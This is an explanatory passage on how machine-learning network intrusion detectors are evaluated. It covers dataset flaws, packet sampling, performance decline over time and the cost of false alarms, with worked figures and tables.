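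On CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 for separating attacks from benign traffic fell from 0.997 with a random split to 0.596 when whole attacks were held out of training. In the stricter test, the best model detected only 47% of malicious flows. That test also used fewer benign training examples and sometimes included attack tools absent from the training data, so the random split may not explain the whole difference.

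On a corrected version of the dataset, the best F1 with whole attacks held out was 0.949. So although random splitting had inflated the detectors' scores, faults in the original data had probably lowered their scores in this test. The corrected version also included only successful attacks, which may have been easier to recognise.

One of Campos's models detected cross-site scripting surprisingly well. This attack hides malicious code in the content of a web page or form, but flow records don't contain that content. Campos suspects that the model had learned timing or sizes specific to how the researchers simulated the attack, and so would probably miss real cases.

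Problems like these are common. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite a review of seven popular datasets that found recurring faults, including wrong labels and too little variety. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Catillo and colleagues found that many denial-of-service attacks in public datasets are ineffective or depend on unrealistic server settings.

#### Sampled flow records

Busy networks may record only a sample of their packets, while many laboratory datasets include them all. If a router samples one packet in ten at random, the average gap between packets in the example connection appears as about 5 seconds instead of half a second. Multiplying the packet count by ten corrects the total on average, but it doesn't correct the gaps. A model trained on complete records would therefore receive unfamiliar values even though the traffic had not changed.

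Sampling also makes each record less precise. The number of packets sampled from the connection typically differs from the expected 10 by about 3, an error of 30%. For the host's hourly total of 12,000 packets, the typical error is less than 3%. Sampling therefore distorts coarse totals much less than the statistics of one connection. Counts of connections are an exception, because sampling can miss short connections entirely. A check-in of six packets has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of leaving no record.

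#### Change over time

Networks change as people install new devices and applications, so old training data becomes less representative. *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift* (Jardim Neto and Marcondes, SBSeg 2026) tested four kinds of model in two ways. The static test used a random split of CICIoT2023, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. The test over time used traffic from a trans-Pacific internet link between 2007 and 2024. It trained each model on all the years up to a cutoff and tested it on later years.

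The table shows F1 for attacks, except in the test over time, where it shows F1 for traffic labelled anomalous. The last two columns are averages that start with unseen traffic from the training period.

| Model | Static test | Up to one year later | Up to five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Simple neural network | 0.991 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.989 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
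| Small transformer | 0.989 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The static scores are less impressive than they look because attacks made up 97.7% of the flows. A program that labelled every flow an attack would score 0.988.

The large gap between the static test and the test over time also does not measure the effect of time alone. Jardim Neto and Marcondes warn that the comparison is not controlled, because the two tests used different datasets. The share of anomalous traffic on the Pacific link also varied from 2.1% to 86.3% between years, which affects F1 even if recall and false positive rate stay the same. The decline between the last two columns is better evidence of ageing, because it comes from the same models and the same link.

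The two best models in the test over time classified each flow using the 15 flows before it, while the other two classified each flow on its own. Wider context may therefore help a detector stay accurate over time, but the models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Retraining can help, as elShehaby and Matrawy found, but it requires newly labelled traffic. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) note in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that labelled traffic is scarce and that organisations need it for testing as well as training.

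### How false alarms change the comparison

Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. At five minutes each, a day's alerts would take an analyst about 840 hours to review.

If a detector with coarser features had the same recall but a false positive rate of 1.5%, it would raise about 5,000 more false alerts a day. In Han and colleagues' flood test, the average evasion rate was 57% for packet-based detectors and 37% for flow-based ones. If those rates applied to the fine and coarse detectors respectively, and the attacker disguised all 100 malicious flows, the fine detector would catch about 41 and the coarse one about 60. That is roughly 260 more false alerts for each additional malicious flow caught.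 If the attacker disguised only 10 of the 100 flows, the coarse detector would catch about two more a day, with roughly 2,600 more false alerts for each.

The organisation could instead raise the coarse detector's threshold until its false positive rate returned to 1%. Suppose this lowered its recall on unaltered traffic to 85%. The table shows how many of the 100 malicious flows each detector would then catch.

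| Malicious flows disguised | Fine detector | Coarse detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 85 |
| 10 | 90 | 82 |
| 44 | 71 | 71 |
| 100 | 41 | 54 |

The coarse detector catches more only if the attacker disguises more than about 44% of the malicious flows. With the smaller difference in evasion rates from Han and colleagues' botnet test, 56% against 45%, that threshold rises to 67%. Since nobody has documented malware adapting to such detectors, an organisation would need a specific reason to expect attackers to disguise that many flows.

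The 85% recall is an assumption, and coarse features do not always make a detector less accurate. In Atif and Ali's experiment, discarding some detailed features greatly improved XGBoost on a second network. If a coarse detector raises fewer false alarms on the network where it is used, an organisation should prefer it even if nobody tries to evade it.

Summarizing traffic by host also means the detector makes fewer decisions. If the million flows came from 1,000 hosts, hourly summaries would give 24,000 records a day, and a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 240 false alerts instead of 9,999. However, each alert would cover about 42 flows on average, so analysts might still have to search through about 10,000 harmless flows unless the summaries showed what was suspicious.
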